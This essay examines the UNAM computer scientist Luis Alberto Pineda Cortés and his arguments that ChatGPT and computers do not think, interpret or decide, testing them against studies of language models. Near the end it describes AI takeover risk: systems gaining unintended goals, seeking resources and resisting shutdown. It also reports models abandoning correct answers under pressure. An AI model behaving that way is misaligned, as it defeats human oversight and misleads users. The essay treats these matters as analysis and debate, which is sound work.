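# Luis Alberto Pineda Cortés on the limits of large language models and deep learning

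## Pineda's work and his statements on ChatGPT

Luis Alberto Pineda Cortés is a computer scientist at the Institute for Research in Applied Mathematics and Systems (IIMAS) of the National Autonomous University of Mexico (UNAM). He has worked on artificial intelligence since the 1980s, first on programs that connect language with drawings and conversation, then on service robots, and lately on an artificial memory. In 2023, in the months after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT, he spoke publicly about how it works and argued that it does not think and that fears of machines taking over the world are unfounded.

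### Career and the Golem robots

Pineda was working on language long before there were large language models, the kind of neural network behind ChatGPT. The earliest paper listed in *Luis Alberto Pineda Cortes*, UNAM's public record of his career, dates from 1988. He wrote it with Ewan Klein and John Lee about GRAFLOG, a system for understanding drawings through natural language. In the 2000s he and his colleagues built DIMEx100, a collection of recorded and transcribed Mexican Spanish of the kind used to build speech recognisers. They also worked on dialogue models, which set out in advance the situations a conversation can reach, what the system expects the user to say in each, and what the system does next. People write that structure by hand, so the approach is very different from ChatGPT's.

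By 2010 the group had put dialogue models into a robot tour guide. Pineda sat on the thesis committee of a student who evaluated a spoken card-guessing game, *Golem-Adivina la carta*, at UNAM's science museum Universum. Another student programmed the "follow me" test of RoboCup@Home, a competition for household robots. In 2013 Pineda and his colleagues published SitLog, a programming language for the tasks of service robots, and began Golem III with money from CONACYT, Mexico's science council. The last Golem III grant ended in 2019.

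A service robot helps people with everyday activities. It has to hear a request, work out what the person wants, look around, move, and change its plan when its assumptions prove wrong. In *Inteligencia artificial* (2023), an issue of the UNAM magazine Nuevos Diálogos, Pineda and the philosopher Raymundo Morado describe Golem-III as a robot with a reasoning system and a knowledge base whose conclusions can be withdrawn.

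His more recent work has moved toward theory. The Mexican Academy of Computing published his book *Racionalidad computacional* ("Computational rationality"), of 252 pages, in 2021. His article "The mode of computing", on what computing is and how it relates to natural intelligence, came out in the journal *Cognitive Systems Research* in 2024. Between 2021 and 2023 he and his colleagues also published four papers on the entropic associative memory, a design that stores many items on top of one another in one table. A UNAM grant for that research runs to the end of 2026. UNAM promoted him in January 2024 to its highest regular research grade. (Anyone who looks up the record should take its list of papers with some care. It includes a chemistry abstract from 2005 and a run of papers on automated planning that look like the work of namesakes.)

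### What he means by artificial intelligence

Pineda defines artificial intelligence as a discipline of scientific and technological research that aims to model the processes of the mind with computing machines. This wording comes from *UNAM explica cuáles son los alcances y limitaciones de Chat GPT*, Generación Universitaria's summary of his interview with the magazine UNAM Global. The definition describes a research programme, so a chatbot is at most one of its products. Whether the chatbot models any part of the mind well is a separate question.

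Pineda takes the programme from Alan Turing, the British mathematician who asked in 1950 whether machines can think. In *Inteligencia Artificial y Natural*, a draft textbook chapter, Pineda (2020) reads Turing as proposing machines that simulate mental processes, not as claiming that the brain is a computer and the mind its program. To avoid arguing over the word "think", Turing proposed an imitation game, which a machine wins if people cannot tell its conversation from a human being's. Turing also named two ways for a machine to gain knowledge, from people who supply it or by learning from its surroundings, and Pineda calls both necessary. Turing picked chess and understanding English as practical starting points towards the general goal of a machine that equals or even surpasses human mental abilities.

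The definition does not rule out that goal. Morado and Pineda wrote in Nuevos Diálogos that reproducing the whole of human intelligence will take time, and that not everything intelligent can be computed *yet*. This position is less sweeping than the headline claim that ChatGPT does not think might suggest.

"Computing machine" also has an exact meaning here. In 1936 Turing described an ideal device that consists only of a tape, a scanner, a control unit and a table. The tape is divided into cells, each holding one symbol. The scanner reads or replaces the symbol in a cell and moves one cell at a time. The control unit is always in one of a finite number of states. For every pair of state and symbol, the table gives the operation to perform and the next state.

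Pineda explains the Turing machine with the column addition that Mexican children learn in primary school, where squared paper replaces the tape and a pencil replaces the head. To add 236 and 427, the machine starts at the 6, reads it and moves down, now in a state that records the 6. It reads the 7 below, moves down to an empty cell, writes 3, carries 1, and goes to the top of the next column to the left. When it stops, the paper shows 663. Pineda regards these steps as a model of a child's mental process when adding, and they are probably the clearest small example of what his definition of AI requires.

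The example depends on the notation, because "111" means three as a tally, seven in binary and one hundred and eleven in decimal. The machine handles the marks the same way whatever anyone takes them to stand for, so somebody has to choose the notation first.

### Symbolic AI and neural networks

Researchers have pursued the programme in two main ways. One, symbolic AI, represents knowledge as explicit symbols and uses rules to draw conclusions from them. Its best-known products were expert systems, which, as the journalist Octavio Olvera explains in the same issue of Nuevos Diálogos, held the knowledge of human specialists in rules of the form "if A, then B". Anyone can read the rules to see why such a system reached its answer. But someone has to write those rules and account for the many exceptions to them.

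Exceptions are hard to handle in ordinary logic because adding a premise never removes a conclusion. Much of Pineda's robot work therefore uses non-monotonic reasoning, in which new information can cancel a conclusion. Suppose a robot starts from the premise that drinks are usually in the kitchen and concludes that the juice is there. If it then sees the juice on the living-room table, it drops that conclusion but keeps the premise. Morado and Pineda point out that such reasoning is fallible, as is a good deal of the human intelligence that AI tries to reproduce. They add that a system that reasons this way can also learn from its errors and correct itself.

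Neural networks work differently, in that nobody writes rules for them. A network consists of many simple units joined by connections, and each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. In standard training, a program gives the network an example, compares the output with the right answer, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Deep learning applies this procedure to networks with many layers. What the network learns is spread over all its weights, so it usually contains no rule that a person could read.

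In Nuevos Diálogos, Morado and Pineda write that this approach has had three lives. The first two rose and declined, while the third, deep learning, was at its peak when they wrote and had overcome barriers that had seemed insurmountable. They attribute its success to a combination of learning algorithms known since the last century and later improved, masses of data from the internet and sensors, and hardware and software that could process all this cheaply. Olvera dates the turning point to 2012, when AlexNet, a network from computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's group, won an image recognition contest.

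Pineda sees value in deep learning, at least in this essay. He and Morado describe deep networks as general-purpose approximators for scientific problems that have no analytic model, or none that a computer can work through, and they expect large benefits from using them to predict how proteins fold. Their reservation is that networks, which connect perception with action, are weak at thought, whereas symbolic systems model thought but take interpretation for granted. Language models fit awkwardly into this division because they are neural networks whose input and output are language.

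### How a language model produces text

In a talk on 29 August 2023, Pineda described the basic idea of the mechanism as predicting the language to be produced from the language already observed (Rueda, 2023, *La AMC y el C3 inauguran CITA con un panel interdisciplinario*). His example was Sor Juana Inés de la Cruz, the seventeenth-century Mexican nun and poet. When the user types "Sor Juana", the system extends this to "Sor Juana fue una" ("Sor Juana was a"), feeds the result back into itself, arrives at "Sor Juana fue una escritora" ("a writer"), and so on.

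In a little more detail, the program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network takes the tokens so far and computes a probability for every token that could come next. After "Sor Juana fue una", the token for "escritora" might get a high probability, "monja" (nun) another high one, and "bicicleta" next to nothing. The program picks one token, often with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. The probability of a whole sentence is then a product of such steps:

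P(Sor Juana fue una escritora) = P(Sor) × P(Juana | Sor) × P(fue | Sor Juana) × P(una | Sor Juana fue) × P(escritora | Sor Juana fue una)

The bar means "given that the text so far is". In training, the network receives real text with the continuation hidden, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. Developers can use so much text because the correct answers are already in it, so nobody has to label anything at this stage.

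Pineda told his audience that the makers of ChatGPT had spent a whole year training it on all the text available on the internet in 2021, using many supercomputers and a tremendous amount of energy. "All" is too strong, since developers select and filter what they collect. The year 2021 was when the collection stopped. This makes little difference to the Sor Juana example, because the original ChatGPT had no encyclopedia entry on her to consult and could write about her only from patterns that training had left in its weights.

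A network trained only this way continues any text, including offensive text. Pineda described the next stage as reinforcement learning that punishes undesirable phrases, such as inappropriate language. According to Rueda, he stressed that very many people work to label and penalise such phrases so that ChatGPT will not produce them. Rueda's article links this work to human rights problems.

Pineda's account, or the part of it in Rueda's article, covers the penalties but not the rewards. In OpenAI's method, people also rank several answers to the same request. A second network learns from the rankings to predict which answers people will prefer. Training then adjusts the language model toward answers that the second network scores highly. This stage does much to turn a model that continues the words "Sor Juana" into one that answers a question about her.

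Developers of 2026 models have added a lot of training on reasoning, in which a model writes out long chains of intermediate steps and receives a reward when its final answer is correct. They also let models use tools such as web search and code, and run them as agents that carry out long tasks, alone or in teams.

### The dated record of his statements

Pineda has made few public statements on these subjects, and their dates matter. The earliest to appear was his essay with Morado, "Inteligencia Artificial: inductiva, falible, reflejo de la humana" ("Artificial intelligence: inductive, fallible, a reflection of the human kind"), in the April–June 2023 issue of Nuevos Diálogos. The essay does not mention ChatGPT, which was several months old by then, perhaps because Pineda and Morado wrote it before the release. In a footnote, they say they consulted the web page they cite on 31 October 2022,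 a month before ChatGPT came out. They also write that it remains very difficult to design intelligent behaviour such as conversation in highly complex settings, a claim few people would have left unqualified in the spring of 2023. The essay is good evidence of Pineda's views on neural networks in general, but it provides none about his view of ChatGPT.

It is also a joint work, and its views should be attributed to both men except on whether machines can have rights. On that question, they note that opinions differ and give Pineda's own view that AI systems cannot make genuine decisions.

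The talk, "Turing, ChatGPT y las promesas de la Inteligencia Artificial" ("Turing, ChatGPT and the promises of artificial intelligence"), is Pineda's fullest dated statement about ChatGPT itself. He gave it at the first of a series of monthly meetings organised by the Mexican Academy of Sciences and UNAM's Center for Complexity Sciences. Rueda's article is dated 8 July 2023 in its header, but the text places the event on "Tuesday 29 August". The header date is almost certainly wrong, because 29 August 2023 was a Tuesday and the article reports the event as already past. Rueda works in the Center's communication unit and sat on the panel that followed the talk. Her article summarises the event with a few quotations and links to a video of it.

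The UNAM Global interview is harder to date. It is known only from an undated summary by Generación Universitaria, which mixes Pineda's words with general remarks about ChatGPT. The interview probably took place between ChatGPT's release and the autumn of 2023, when OpenAI moved forward the 2021 information cutoff that the summary describes as ChatGPT's main limitation. In the interview, Pineda called ChatGPT surprisingly precise and saw no harm in using it as a search engine, provided that users analyse the answers, compare them with other sources and put them in context.

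*ChatGPT*, an index page of the university newspaper Gaceta UNAM, lists another article that may be relevant, "Contra la IA, intereses económicos" ("Against AI, economic interests"). Its teaser names Pineda but breaks off mid-sentence. The index gives no date, though the article's place in the list suggests mid-2023 or earlier. The title could mean that economic interests are behind the opposition to AI, or something else, so it is not enough to attribute a view to him. None of the dated items concerns a model released after 2023.

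## Arguments about understanding, symbols and decisions

Most of Pineda's reasons for denying that computers think predate ChatGPT. He developed them in papers on the theory of computing from 2018 onwards. They concern digital computers in general, so a chatbot's successes or mistakes do little to weaken or strengthen them. The exception is his claim that neural networks cannot manipulate symbols, which researchers can now test by examining the models' internal workings.

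### Data, information and interpretation

In their Nuevos Diálogos essay, Morado and Pineda explain the difference between data and information with a tree trunk. A drawing of its growth rings is a datum, a record on a material medium. Someone who reads the rings as the tree's age has information, which is at first a belief and becomes knowledge once something confirms it. In the same way, the signals that telescopes collect are only data until astronomers interpret them. Morado and Pineda think it an exaggeration to call a large store of data a "knowledge bank". Together with a premise that Pineda defends elsewhere, this gives an argument about machines:

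1. Data become information, belief or knowledge only when someone interprets them.
2. Computers transform data but do not interpret them.
3. So computers have no information, beliefs or knowledge of their own.

The premise about data is mostly a choice of words. Many scientists would say that a tree's rings carry information about its age whether or not anybody looks at them. The argument depends little on this choice, because Pineda could make the same point with the word "meaning". It depends mostly on the premise that computers do not interpret.

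Pineda defends that premise in *The mode of computing* (2024), using an idea from the AI pioneer Allen Newell. Newell described a digital computer as a stack of levels, each with its own terms and laws. From bottom to top, the levels are physical phenomena, circuits, the symbols that programs manipulate, and knowledge. Pineda reserves the knowledge level for human knowledge, so the machine itself stops at the symbol level. He also widens the symbol level into what he calls the mode of computing, because some computers do not use symbols. An analogue computer, for instance, gets its result from a physical process such as a current in a circuit. *A Distributed Extension of the Turing Machine* (2018) had already used the term "mode of computing".

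| Level | Digital computer | Brain, if brains compute |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Interpretations that people make | The individual's own interpretations and experience |
| Mode of computing | Manipulation of symbols by algorithms | Unknown |
| Lower levels | Circuits, devices, physics | Neural circuits, neurons, chemistry |

His clearest example is Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a nineteenth-century design for a mechanical computer. Its gears would have represented numbers the way a clock's hands represent the time, and a clock does not understand time. Modern computers use digits in electronic memory instead of gears, but in Pineda's view people still supply the meaning.

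Pineda goes further and holds that there is no computation without interpretation. On his view, if humans and all other interpreting animals died out and the data centres kept running, the machines would go on changing their electrical states but would no longer be computing. He accepts this odd result because he thinks that otherwise bodily organs and even the whole universe could count as computers, and the word would mean very little.

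Pineda says that if brains compute, the computing engine and the interpreter are the same individual. He has become more cautious about whether they do. In an earlier version of the article, *The Mode of Computing* (2019), he stated outright that brains perform natural computing, but in 2024 he wrote that they do so "in case it does exist". He thinks that if nobody finds the brain's mode of computing, science should drop the idea that the mind computes, as it dropped the ether. In his view, finding it would amount to solving the hard problem of consciousness, which is to explain why physical processes come with experience. He regards computing, interpreting and consciousness as three aspects of one phenomenon.

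This caution weakens his case against machines. Pineda argues that a Turing machine cannot interpret because its tape, scanner and table include nothing that interprets. But a single neuron includes nothing that interprets either, and in the 2019 version he wrote that a neuron is not a computer on its own and that everything depends on the circuit it belongs to. If brains interpret because of some organisation that nobody has yet described, then nobody can check whether a given machine has it. The argument therefore supports the claim that no one has shown that computers interpret, which is much weaker than his conclusion that they do not.

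He could reply (this is a reconstruction) that marks in a computer, such as the string "111", have no meaning until someone chooses a convention, whereas a person thinking of the number three doesn't need anyone else to settle which number it is. The difference looks real, and anyone who claims that a machine has overcome it should explain how.

The philosopher John Searle made a similar point in 1980 with his Chinese room thought experiment. A person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following written instructions, and understands none of it. Critics answered that the room as a whole might understand. Pineda sides with Searle, who objected that stomachs and thermostats would then have to be conscious, since they also turn inputs into outputs. This doesn't seem to me to refute the critics, whose position requires only that some systems understand.

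Pineda holds that a robot could behave exactly like a person and still lack consciousness, so no performance could settle whether a machine is conscious. He also denies that putting a computer into a body gives its states meaning, and this objection would apply to his own Golem robots.

### Symbols, networks and thought

Morado and Pineda hold that networks are weak at thought, and they also make the stronger claim that networks cannot manipulate symbols. They treat thought, including decision-making, as something done with symbols. Symbolic AI, however, leaves out interpretation. A program can reason correctly from "Tweety is a bird", but something else has to establish that the shape in the camera image is a bird.

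Tweety is also the standard example of non-monotonic reasoning, the kind that Golem-III uses. Suppose a knowledge base contains four sentences:

- Birds normally fly.
- Penguins are birds.
- Penguins do not fly.
- Tweety is a bird.

The program concludes that Tweety flies, because birds normally fly and nothing marks Tweety as an exception. Then someone adds that Tweety is a penguin. The rules about birds and penguins now conflict, and the program follows the penguin rule because it is more specific. It withdraws "Tweety flies" and concludes that Tweety does not fly. All four original sentences stay in place, so the program can still use the fact that Tweety is a bird in other inferences. With the classical rule "all birds fly", the new fact would have produced a contradiction.

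This matters for a service robot, which has to act under uncertainty. Morado and Pineda value such systems for their ability to block a risky inference in one context and allow it in another.

Withdrawing conclusions does not separate symbolic systems from language models, however. Extra text can lower the probability that a model gives to a continuation as easily as raise it:

P(flies | bird) is high, but P(flies | bird, penguin) is low.

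The main difference is that people can read the robot's rules, whereas a network's equivalent is encoded in its weights and hard to read. It is unclear whether that equivalent includes anything like symbols.

In the 2024 article, Pineda cites the mathematical result that a recurrent neural network, one that feeds its output back into itself, can in principle express any Turing machine. Yet he also writes that networks cannot express syntactic structure, although ChatGPT had been producing grammatical sentences for a year when he last revised the article in November 2023. His claim that symbolic reasoning is possibly the greatest challenge for deep networks is more defensible, and it is about what trained networks do.

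Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for symbols in Llama3-70B, an open language model. They gave it patterns of arbitrary words, such as "cup tree cup", "moon salt moon", "lamp rope", where the right continuation is "lamp". The rule is ABA, and no familiar association between the words gives the answer away. The model got 95% right. Yang and colleagues traced this to three groups of attention heads, the parts of a network that bring information from earlier words to later ones:

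- Symbol abstraction heads, in the early layers, turn each word into a variable, A or B, according to which words match.
- Symbolic induction heads, in the middle layers, predict which variable comes next.
- Retrieval heads, in the later layers, find the word that currently belongs to that variable.

To check that the model relied on these heads, Yang and colleagues built pairs of prompts in which the same word played A in one and B in the other. Copying the heads' activity from one prompt into the other shifted the model's answers as the theory predicted. When they disabled the most important heads, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. Disabling comparison heads had that effect only once almost all of them were off. The evidence comes from one simple task, and the copying experiments used just 20 prompts. They describe the mechanism as approximate because the variables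 kept some trace of the particular words.

There is broader evidence from McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*. They asked whether a formula built from symbols could replace a network's internal representations. In the formula, every item (a "filler") has a position (a "role"). In "cats chase dogs", the filler "cats" has the role of subject. With a vector f for each filler and r for each role, the representation is

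W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

Here ⊗ multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other, and W and b convert the result to the network's format. The formula gives "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" different representations, whereas adding up the word vectors would give them the same one.

McCoy and colleagues put the formula's output in place of the representations that GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, had computed for its input. Across six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and grammar, average accuracy fell by at most 2.36 percentage points. They could also edit single parts, such as changing the internal 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 to an 8, which should change the answer from −14 to −34. Edits of this type worked 97.8% of the time, and the average over 31 types was 90.3%. However, the researchers supplied the roles themselves, with a separate scheme for each task. A good fit alone would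 show only that a symbolic description suits the network. The successful edits are stronger evidence because they show that the network's behaviour depends on the structure described.

The best evidence for Pineda's view comes from *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (Li and Webb, 2026). (Webb also worked on the Llama study.) Li and Webb trained small networks from scratch on ABA and ABB patterns and varied the training data. In the most biased data, each word appeared only as A or only as B, so a network could succeed by memorising each word's role. Networks trained on this data scored near the maximum on ordinary test items. But swapping their internal representations of the roles, which should make a network give the other rule's answer, had almost no effect. The same swap worked 98% of the time in networks trained on unbiased data. Networks trained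 on biased data with a vocabulary of only 100 words also failed when the test reversed the words' roles.

A network can therefore answer correctly from word associations, with no sign of the symbolic mechanism, which is close to what Pineda suspects. But the mechanism was missing because of the training data. With the vocabulary held at 100 words, raising the number of rules from two to ten raised the swap's success rate from 5% to 95%. Even a plain network without attention developed the mechanism when its data were varied enough. These models were small and reproduced only the first of the three stages found in Llama, so the results do not transfer directly to commercial systems.

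The claim that neural networks cannot manipulate symbols is therefore wrong, but it is still true that correct answers alone do not show that a network is manipulating them. Pineda could reply that "A" and "B" are the researchers' labels and that only the researchers interpret them, though this is another reconstruction of his position. He wrote in 2019 that the distinction between symbolic and sub-symbolic systems is a product of human interpretation and is not in the machine. If so, lacking symbols cannot be a defect of neural networks in particular, and only his argument about interpretation remains.

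### Decisions, free will and rights

Pineda's own argument about decisions, which the essay does not attribute to Morado, runs roughly like this:

1. Genuine decisions require free will, and free will requires intentionality, the property of a mental state of being about something.
2. AI systems lack intentionality.
3. So they make no genuine decisions, and for the same reason they cannot have rights.

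Pineda argues that when a computer plays chess, the programmer makes the decisions. The program fixes every move in advance, although the programmer will not know any of them, because people cannot search through so many positions. He says the same of programs that drive cars or control automatic weapons.

Behind this is a theory about freedom and uncertainty, which he sets out in *Entropy, Computing and Rationality* (2020). A free decision needs more than one possible outcome, and Pineda measures the openness of a situation by its entropy:

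s = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of each outcome. Four equally likely outcomes give an entropy of 2 bits, and a single certain outcome gives 0. A Turing machine always has an entropy of 0, so Pineda holds that its "decisions" are predetermined. He conjectures that decisions are most productive at moderate entropy. Workers on a rigid production line have nothing to decide, while people in an earthquake decide a great deal and achieve little. This is a proposal for future tests, and he reports no measurements of it.

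Chess is an awkward example for Pineda because in the 2020 paper he lists chess programs among machines that are "genuinely non-deterministic", since a position can have several good moves. In his draft textbook, he argues that such a set of options breaks down into ordinary functions, each with a fixed result, which could resolve the difficulty. In his view, random numbers do not make a machine non-deterministic either, because a computer's pseudo-random numbers follow a fixed sequence and a random signal from outside is just another input. The same argument would apply to the randomness with which a chatbot picks its next word.

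A more serious difficulty is that nobody writes the rules that a trained network learns. Pineda knew this. In 2019 he described AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, Go and shogi only from their rules and random play. Its programmers did not choose its style of play. Pineda could reply (again a reconstruction) that the people who set up the training precondition the result, even if they do not foresee it. His own wording allows this, since he says that a machine's decisions are preprogrammed "and/or" preconditioned.

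Saying that AlphaZero's programmers decided on the move keeps Pineda's position consistent, but only by stretching the word "decide". Pineda thinks a genuine decision requires an intention, and the programmers had no intention about a position they never imagined, so the natural conclusion from his view is that nobody decided on the move.

Human choices may be determined too. Pineda rejects determinism, but in 2020 he called it a deep question whether events are ever truly spontaneous or people merely lack information about them. If an outside random signal is only a hidden input to a computer, a random event in a neuron might be only a hidden input to a person. Many philosophers hold that a determined choice can still be free if it comes from the person's own reasons. Pineda could similarly rely on intentionality alone and argue that people's choices are about something, unlike a chess program's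 moves. This is probably his best reply, but it would make his argument about decisions depend entirely on his claim that machines cannot interpret.

Pineda assigns the decision to the programmer but says that ethical responsibility falls on whoever uses the program in a particular situation. He compares a program to a work of art, neither good nor bad in itself. A sensible reading is that the programmer determines what the program will do, and the user makes a separate decision to rely on it. This works reasonably well for an officer who deploys an automatic weapon, but badly for a passenger whose self-driving car hits someone, because the passenger knows far less about the program than the people who wrote it. Unless "user" includes the company that put the car on the road, the responsibility falls on the wrong person.

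The step from free will to rights is the weakest part of the argument. Babies have rights although nobody expects them to make free and considered decisions, and many people would say the same of animals. Pineda could instead base rights on experience, which his 2024 article attributes to humans and animals with sufficiently developed nervous systems but not to machines. That would include babies and many animals and exclude computers. He does not make this argument in the essay, and he would need to justify his confidence that no machine has experiences when, by his own account, nobody yet knows what produces them in brains.

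## ChatGPT's errors and Pineda's forecasts

In his August 2023 talk, Pineda also cited ChatGPT's mistakes as a reason to deny that it thinks. This argument relies little on the theory of computing. Anyone can check claims about such mistakes, and a newer model can make them outdated. Pineda went on from this argument to a forecast about machines and power, and he added others about work and education.

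### The argument from contradiction

According to Rueda, Pineda called ChatGPT a "fluctuating" tool and argued roughly like this:

1. ChatGPT says false things, contradicts itself and makes errors of judgement.
2. Being obstinate and contradictory is a sign of not thinking.
3. So ChatGPT is not thinking.

The premises don't quite fit together, because only the second mentions obstinacy, and a sign can also be misleading. New information could overturn the conclusion, just as it could overturn the conclusion that Tweety flies. By the standards of Pineda's own work on reasoning, the conclusion therefore needs to be reconsidered whenever the systems change.

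The first premise was true of ChatGPT in 2023. Rueda gives no examples and mentions no test, so Pineda was probably drawing on his experience of one product. Other researchers had measured the problem by then. In *Self-contradictory Hallucinations of Large Language Models*, Mündler, He and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT write descriptions of people and things, then write individual sentences again from the same context, and checked whether both versions could be true. They found contradictions in 17.7% of its sentences. "Fluctuating" describes this well, because the program picks its words partly at random. A model with no firm information about someone's birthplace may name one city in the first run and another in the second.

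Errors and contradictions are not enough to show that ChatGPT doesn't think, since people make mistakes and contradict themselves too. In their Nuevos Diálogos essay, Morado and Pineda recall that researchers in AI's first decades aimed for infallible answers but eventually accepted that something can be intelligent without being infallible. They joke that some humans, apparently including themselves, often seem unable to pass Turing's test of conversation.

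Counting a machine's bad behaviour against it is also in some tension with Pineda's view that no performance could settle whether a machine is conscious, if that means flawless behaviour would not count in its favour. He can hold both views if consistency is necessary for thought but not sufficient. But humans think without being strictly consistent, so strict consistency is not necessary either.

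The argument would be better if it relied on ChatGPT's obstinacy instead of its errors. The Spanish word *obcecado* describes someone so fixed on an idea that they cannot see what is in front of them. People who think make mistakes, but they can notice the evidence and change their minds, as the robot did about the juice. The argument would then depend on whether language models revise their answers when they should.

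### How well language models revise

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested something close to obstinacy. They split complete instructions for tasks such as writing code or solving a maths problem into pieces, and a simulated user revealed one piece per turn. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, average performance was 39% lower than when the models received the whole instruction at once. The models did nearly as well as with the original when all the pieces came in a single message, so the splitting itself did little harm. The models tended to guess at missing details, offer a full solution too early, and then rely on that solution even after later messages showed the guess was wrong.

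The opposite fault is to give up a correct answer because somebody objects. In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro mathematical and medical questions and then disputed the answers. The models changed their answers in 58% of cases, to a correct answer in 44% of all cases and to an incorrect one in 15%. Objections that included citations were the most likely to make a model abandon a correct answer.

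These models changed their answers more often for the better than for the worse, but they responded to pressure as well as to evidence. This supports the improved argument as applied to the models of 2024 and early 2025. The strength of that support is hard to judge because neither study put people through the same conversations, and people also cling to first guesses and give in to confident objectors. The models in both studies are also well behind those of December 2026.

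Models can also be better or worse at revising their answers, but Pineda's conclusion that they don't think is categorical. Given his arguments about interpretation, he would almost certainly hold to it even if a future model revised its answers as well as a careful person does. ChatGPT's errors may have made his view more persuasive to an audience in 2023, but the view doesn't depend on them.

### What AI systems have done since 2023

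In Nuevos Diálogos, Morado and Pineda forecast that reproducing all of human intelligence would take time, but they gave no date. They noted that conversation remained hard and agreed with Turing that holding an intelligent conversation on any subject is an important sign of intelligence.

The Remote Labor Index, one measure of AI progress, gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do and counts how often the result is at least as good as the human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%.

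Mathematics provides a cleaner case, because a computer can check the result. The 3-SAT problem asks whether a list of conditions can all be true together, where each condition has the form "this or that or the other". With n yes-or-no variables there are 2ⁿ combinations to try, so ten extra variables multiply the work by 1,024. Clever algorithms do better than trying everything. But many computer scientists believed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which in a simple form states that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least about

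2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c > 0.

OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that Lean, a program that checks proofs, had verified the proof. Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), where 2^o(n) means that the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. An internal Claude model had found the core algorithm with no human input.

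These results are hard to square with the claim in the joint essay that neural networks are very limited at modelling thought, if that is a claim about performance. Few activities are more clearly symbolic reasoning than proving a theorem. Lean also rejects a proof at the first step that does not follow, so a proof that passes is free of the contradictions Pineda complained about. (The same model may of course still contradict itself in conversation.)

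Pineda's forecast that reproducing all human intelligence will take time has held so far, though it is so vague that little could have refuted it by now. Claude Fable 5.2 still fell short of the professional on more than half of the freelance projects. The index also covers only work that people can do remotely, which excludes most of what a household robot like Golem-III has to do.

The proof does not refute Pineda's claims about meaning. Lean checks that each step follows from the rules, and it would accept the same proof from any source. Pineda can still say that the proof is about 3-SAT only because people read it that way, and no further theorem would change this. But his position has become less informative. In 2023, a listener could reasonably have taken "it does not think" as a warning about what ChatGPT would be unable to do. If a system that does not think can settle a major open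 problem in computer science, the statement no longer helps predict what such systems can do.

### His remarks in November 2026

Pineda returned to the subject at a UNAM forum on the dilemmas of artificial intelligence, in a session on possible futures. Almomento's *Revisan en la UNAM beneficios e implicaciones de la inteligencia artificial* (2026), published on 27 November, reports that he "reiterated" that AI does not understand and that it carries out orders given by humans. He said that people are agents and inanimate material objects are not, and that people are alive and have intentionality, feelings, free will and consciousness. Sociedad Noticias' *UNAM analiza los riesgos de la inteligencia artificial y plantea una estrategia* (2026), published the same day, gives much the same account. The two articles are similar enough that they may share a press release, so they are probably not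 independent evidence.

Neither article mentions ChatGPT's errors. The reasons they report are all about what people are, which fits the idea that the errors were never essential to Pineda's view. He may still hold the argument from contradiction, since a few sentences in a newspaper cannot cover everything he said. The articles also name no particular model, so his only detailed public verdict on a language model is still the one about the ChatGPT of 2023.

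Pineda says that AI carries out human orders. An order can specify every step, as the table of a Turing machine does, or only the result. Someone at Anthropic presumably set the Claude model to work, but nobody told it how to solve 3-SAT faster, because nobody knew. Pineda's statement is true of such a system in the sense that people start it and choose its task. It would be false if it meant that people already know the steps, but his example of the chess programmer who cannot foresee the program's moves suggests that he does not mean this.

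### Could a machine dominate without thinking?

Rueda reports that Pineda called the idea that machines will dominate the world unfounded. She presents this as following from his claim that ChatGPT does not think, but the linking words "that is why" are hers, so the connection may have been looser in the talk. He also called the fear of AI unfounded in the interview that Generación Universitaria summarises.

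The inference holds only if nothing can dominate without thinking. This is plausible if one pictures the machines of science fiction, which want power or resent their makers. Morado and Pineda write in Nuevos Diálogos that cinema and television transfer human qualities to machines. They compare computers to toys that children treat as people. The children behave differently, but the toys do not become human. If people fear AI only because they imagine a machine with ambitions, showing that AI has no mind would remove the fear.

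The usual argument for AI risk, by contrast, is that developers are building systems that are increasingly good at bringing about results, and letting them act with less and less supervision. Training may give a system goals its developers did not intend. Whatever those goals are, having resources and staying switched on will usually help the system achieve them, so a capable enough system might take control from people or resist giving it back.

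"Pursuing" can describe behaviour here. A chess program reliably steers games towards checkmate, and it protects its queen because losing the queen makes checkmate harder. The program still beats its programmer, although on Pineda's view it intends nothing by these moves.

This argument has weak points. Training might not produce such behaviour, people might notice it in time, and systems might never become capable enough to overcome resistance. These are questions about what AI systems can do and how they behave, and knowing whether the systems think, in Pineda's sense, wouldn't settle any of them. His forecast may turn out to be right, but he gave a poor reason for it.

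Turing, whose name was in the title of the talk, did not share Pineda's confidence. In a 1951 lecture, "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory", he said that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control".

The joint essay gives examples of machines causing harm without thinking. Morado and Pineda write that AI applications have helped to manipulate public opinion, eliminated jobs, caused deaths when self-driving cars ran people over, and made it possible to deploy military robots that kill soldiers on their own side. They add that AI helps states and large corporations watch people. They compare computing technology to a bank where ordinary citizens can enter only the first floor, companies can reach the second, and only governments and the largest conglomerates can reach the third. These points suggest that domination by the people and institutions that control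 the machines is a more realistic worry than domination by the machines themselves. That worry is serious, but it does not make fear of the machines unfounded.

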